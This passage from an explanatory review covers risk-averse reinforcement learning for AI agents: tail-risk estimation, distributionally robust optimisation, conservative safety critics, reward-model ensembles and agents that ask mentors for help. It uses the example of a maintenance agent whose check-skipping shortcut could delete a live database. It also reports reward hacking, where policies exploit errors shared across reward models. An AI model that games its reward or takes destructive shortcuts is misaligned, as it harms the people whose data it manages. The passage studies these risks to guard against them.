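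Here σ and ξ are the distribution's scale and shape, and s is the fraction of losses that exceed u, divided by α. If 1% of an agent's runs lose more than 1,000 dollars and σ is 1,000 dollars, the average loss in the worst 1 in 10,000 runs is about 11,700 dollars when ξ is 0.2 and 24,800 dollars when ξ is 0.4.

In one simulation, Davar and colleagues wanted to reduce the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases, but each training round had only 2,000 runs, so an ordinary estimate would average four losses. The fitted curve could use between 40 and 420, and training approached the best policy faster, especially when the tail was heavy. These simulated losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, which is the most favourable case for the fitted curve. In a more realistic test, the policy chose how much of an option's risk to hedge. The fitted curve again gave smaller errors, though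 neither method reached the best policy.

Their algorithm estimates the effect of each policy parameter separately, which is impractical for a neural network. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) removed this limit by calculating all the effects at once. They trained networks to hedge an option that becomes costly if the share price suddenly jumps.

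| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all market outcomes | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Average, most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Largest loss in the extreme outcomes | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail did better in extreme markets for training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. However, the same simulator produced the training and test data. At its settings, a jump occurs in about one path in 40, so even the smallest training set contained more than a thousand jumps, and the test used unusually large examples of an event already in the training data. The proof that the estimate approaches the true CVaR also assumes that losses above the threshold follow the generalised Pareto distribution exactly.

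Other researchers have applied extreme value theory elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits the distribution to the extremes of an agent's predicted returns for each action, and proves that this makes the estimates less variable. Schwarzer and Niekum also cite a 2025 method by Gao and co-authors that keeps an extreme quantile of cost below a limit.

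Davar and colleagues note that extreme outcomes may lie outside the range of the data because they have not happened yet. But extrapolating to such outcomes with a fitted curve requires data on smaller losses, and 2,000 shortcut runs that each earned exactly 1 contain no losses.

### Looking for the worst case outside the data

Distributionally robust optimisation tries to protect a policy against errors in the data. Designers consider every probability distribution within some distance of the data, find the one under which the policy would do worst, and train the policy to do well under it. Which distributions they consider depends on how they measure distance.

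The most common choice is the KL divergence of the alternative distribution Q from the data P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

If Q gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P, the divergence is infinite. Any finite limit on the divergence therefore excludes every unobserved outcome. If a sample of shortcuts contains no catastrophe, the worst case within the limit is still +1.

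Reversing the divergence to KL(P‖Q) does allow unobserved outcomes. Moving a fraction ε of the probability to one adds −ln(1 − ε) to the divergence, or about ε when ε is small. But the increase is the same whatever the outcome is, so the worst case is the worst outcome designers can imagine. That outcome can be added to the careful procedure as easily as to the shortcut, so it provides no reason to prefer either.

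The Wasserstein distance depends on how different outcomes are from one another. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Moving a fraction ε of the probability over a distance d takes εd of work. If the Wasserstein distance is limited to r, an adversary could turn a fraction r/d of harmless runs into disasters at distance d. The table shows the worst-case average for r = 0.001, if a destroyed database costs 50,000 and is the only bad outcome.

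| Distance from a shortcut to disaster | Distance from a careful run to disaster | Worst-case average, shortcut | Worst-case average, careful procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| 10 | 100 | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | +0.95 | −0.05 |

The method favours the careful procedure only in the second row, where a shortcut is closer to disaster than a careful run is. There is no reason to expect this when distance is measured by counting the words that differ between two logs. Designers could instead count how many things must go wrong before data are lost. After a shortcut, a broken backup is enough, whereas after a careful run the check must also miss the fault. But designers must already understand the danger to define that distance.

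The method also needs the right value for the disaster. If the reward model scores a destroyed database at 1, moving probability to that outcome does not lower the average score.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour

A simpler precaution is to treat anything unlike the data as bad until someone shows otherwise. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a network called a safety critic to overestimate an agent's chance of failure. An added training term raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The two effects largely cancel for familiar actions, so unfamiliar ones get higher risk estimates. Before acting, the agent draws up to 100 possible actions to find one with an acceptable estimated risk. In five simulated robot tasks, this cut catastrophic failures by up to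 half compared with earlier methods.

They also prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure rate designers allow, ζ is sampling error, and Δ is how much the critic overestimates risk. The discount factor γ sets how much later events count, δ limits the policy's change in one update, and ε measures how far the new policy's actions could change the risk of failure. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. The guarantee can therefore be very weak unless each update is tiny.

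The critic needs a signal that marks each failure, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that the agent must fail a few times during training. Without any failures, the critic would have only its deliberate overestimate, which would reflect how unusual an action was but not how dangerous it was.

Some methods accept this and simply avoid the unusual. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, describe an earlier safety filter by Castañeda and co-authors that learns only from safe runs. It works as follows:

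1. A network learns to imitate the actions in the safe runs.
2. From each recorded situation, the method tries random actions.
3. If the network considers an action very unlikely, the method labels the situation it leads to as unsafe.
4. The filter learns to steer the system away from these situations.

Tabbara and Sibai's own filter also learns from unsafe runs, and it discourages high safety ratings for situations that random actions could reach. They report that it kept simulated systems safer than existing filters did, with little loss of performance.

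A filter of the first kind could stop the maintenance agent from deleting a live database if no recorded run had done so, even if nobody had thought of that failure beforehand. But it would allow the shortcut, which appears often in the data and has always ended well there.

Ensembles of reward models have the same strength and weakness. Developers train several models on the same comparisons and use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. Suppose five models score the deletion of a live database at 2.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.4, while an ordinary clean-up scores about 0. Deletion ranks above the clean-up if developers use the average score, but below it if they use the lowest. All five models learned about the shortcut from the same harmless runs, so they will probably all score it near 1.

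*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in later training. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, because all the members sometimes made similar mistakes. Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma suggests that reward models with different pretraining may score the destruction of data differently. But enough comparisons that favour the shortcut could teach them all the same error.

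### Agents that ask for help

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar can't learn whether any of it is safe. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) propose an agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent weights each possible model of the world by how well that model has predicted events so far. It takes the models with the highest weights until their combined weight reaches a chosen level, then judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts.

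Suppose the agent begins with a 90% belief that the shortcut is safe and a 10% belief that it destroys data once in 10,000 runs. After watching the mentor take the shortcut 2,000 times without a loss, it still gives the dangerous model a weight of 8%. An agent that averaged over the two models would value the shortcut at +0.58 and take it. A pessimistic agent that had to consider enough models to reach a combined weight of 95% would include the dangerous one, value the shortcut at −4 and refuse it.

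The required weight determines how long this caution lasts. At 95%, the agent would drop the dangerous model after about 7,500 clean runs, but a dangerous shortcut would have a 47% chance of producing that many. At 99.9%, the agent would wait for about 47,000 clean runs, and a dangerous shortcut would have less than a 1% chance of producing that many.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't cause certain kinds of unprecedented event, even if its designers can't specify which events worry them. The agent avoids these events because it can't rule out that terrible rewards would follow. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor it asks for help, and that it asks less and less often. The proofs assume that one of the agent's models of the world is correct, and the agent would need far more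 computing power than any real machine has.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell (2024) study a related problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. The objective uses a product because a catastrophe can't be undone. For example, an agent that is 99.99% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

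They show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can come close to the mentor's safety while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero. This assumes that the agent can recognise similar situations and that what it learns in one carries over to the others.

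Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If engineers at the company usually skip the backup check, an agent that learns from them may skip it too. The agent must also recognize when a situation is new. A server whose backup system falsely reports success looks like any other server, so the agent has no reason to ask its mentor.

### The price of caution

The loss of usefulness varies widely. Horwitz and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in how often the AI judge preferred their risk-averse policies' answers. In Liu and colleagues' film-review test, models trained on the worst 10% of outcomes scored 0.79 when evaluated on the worst 80%, while those trained on the worst 90% scored 0.89, though results varied a lot between training runs. Xue and colleagues' robots lost most of their reward when trained with PROCO to avoid imagined violations.

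Asking for help also takes someone's time. If the maintenance agent refers 5% of its jobs to an engineer, at a cost of 20 each, the average cost is 1 per job, which is as much as a lucky shortcut gains. If a mistake would lose 50,000, a referral is worthwhile only when it has more than a 1-in-2,500 chance of preventing one. Designers who don't know how likely a mistake is can't tell whether their agent asks too often.

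Defenders of caution can reply that it does not require a model of the disaster. A designer who estimates the danger of deleting a live database must first think of that failure, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. A cautious agent only needs to notice that the action is unlike anything in its data. It should also need to ask for help less often over time, because each answer makes similar situations familiar.

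This argument is good when the agent's own behaviour is new, but much weaker for the shortcut, because the agent has seen it thousands of times. Designers could make the agent ask whenever it was about to skip a check, however often this had gone well, but they would first have to suspect that skipping checks was dangerous.
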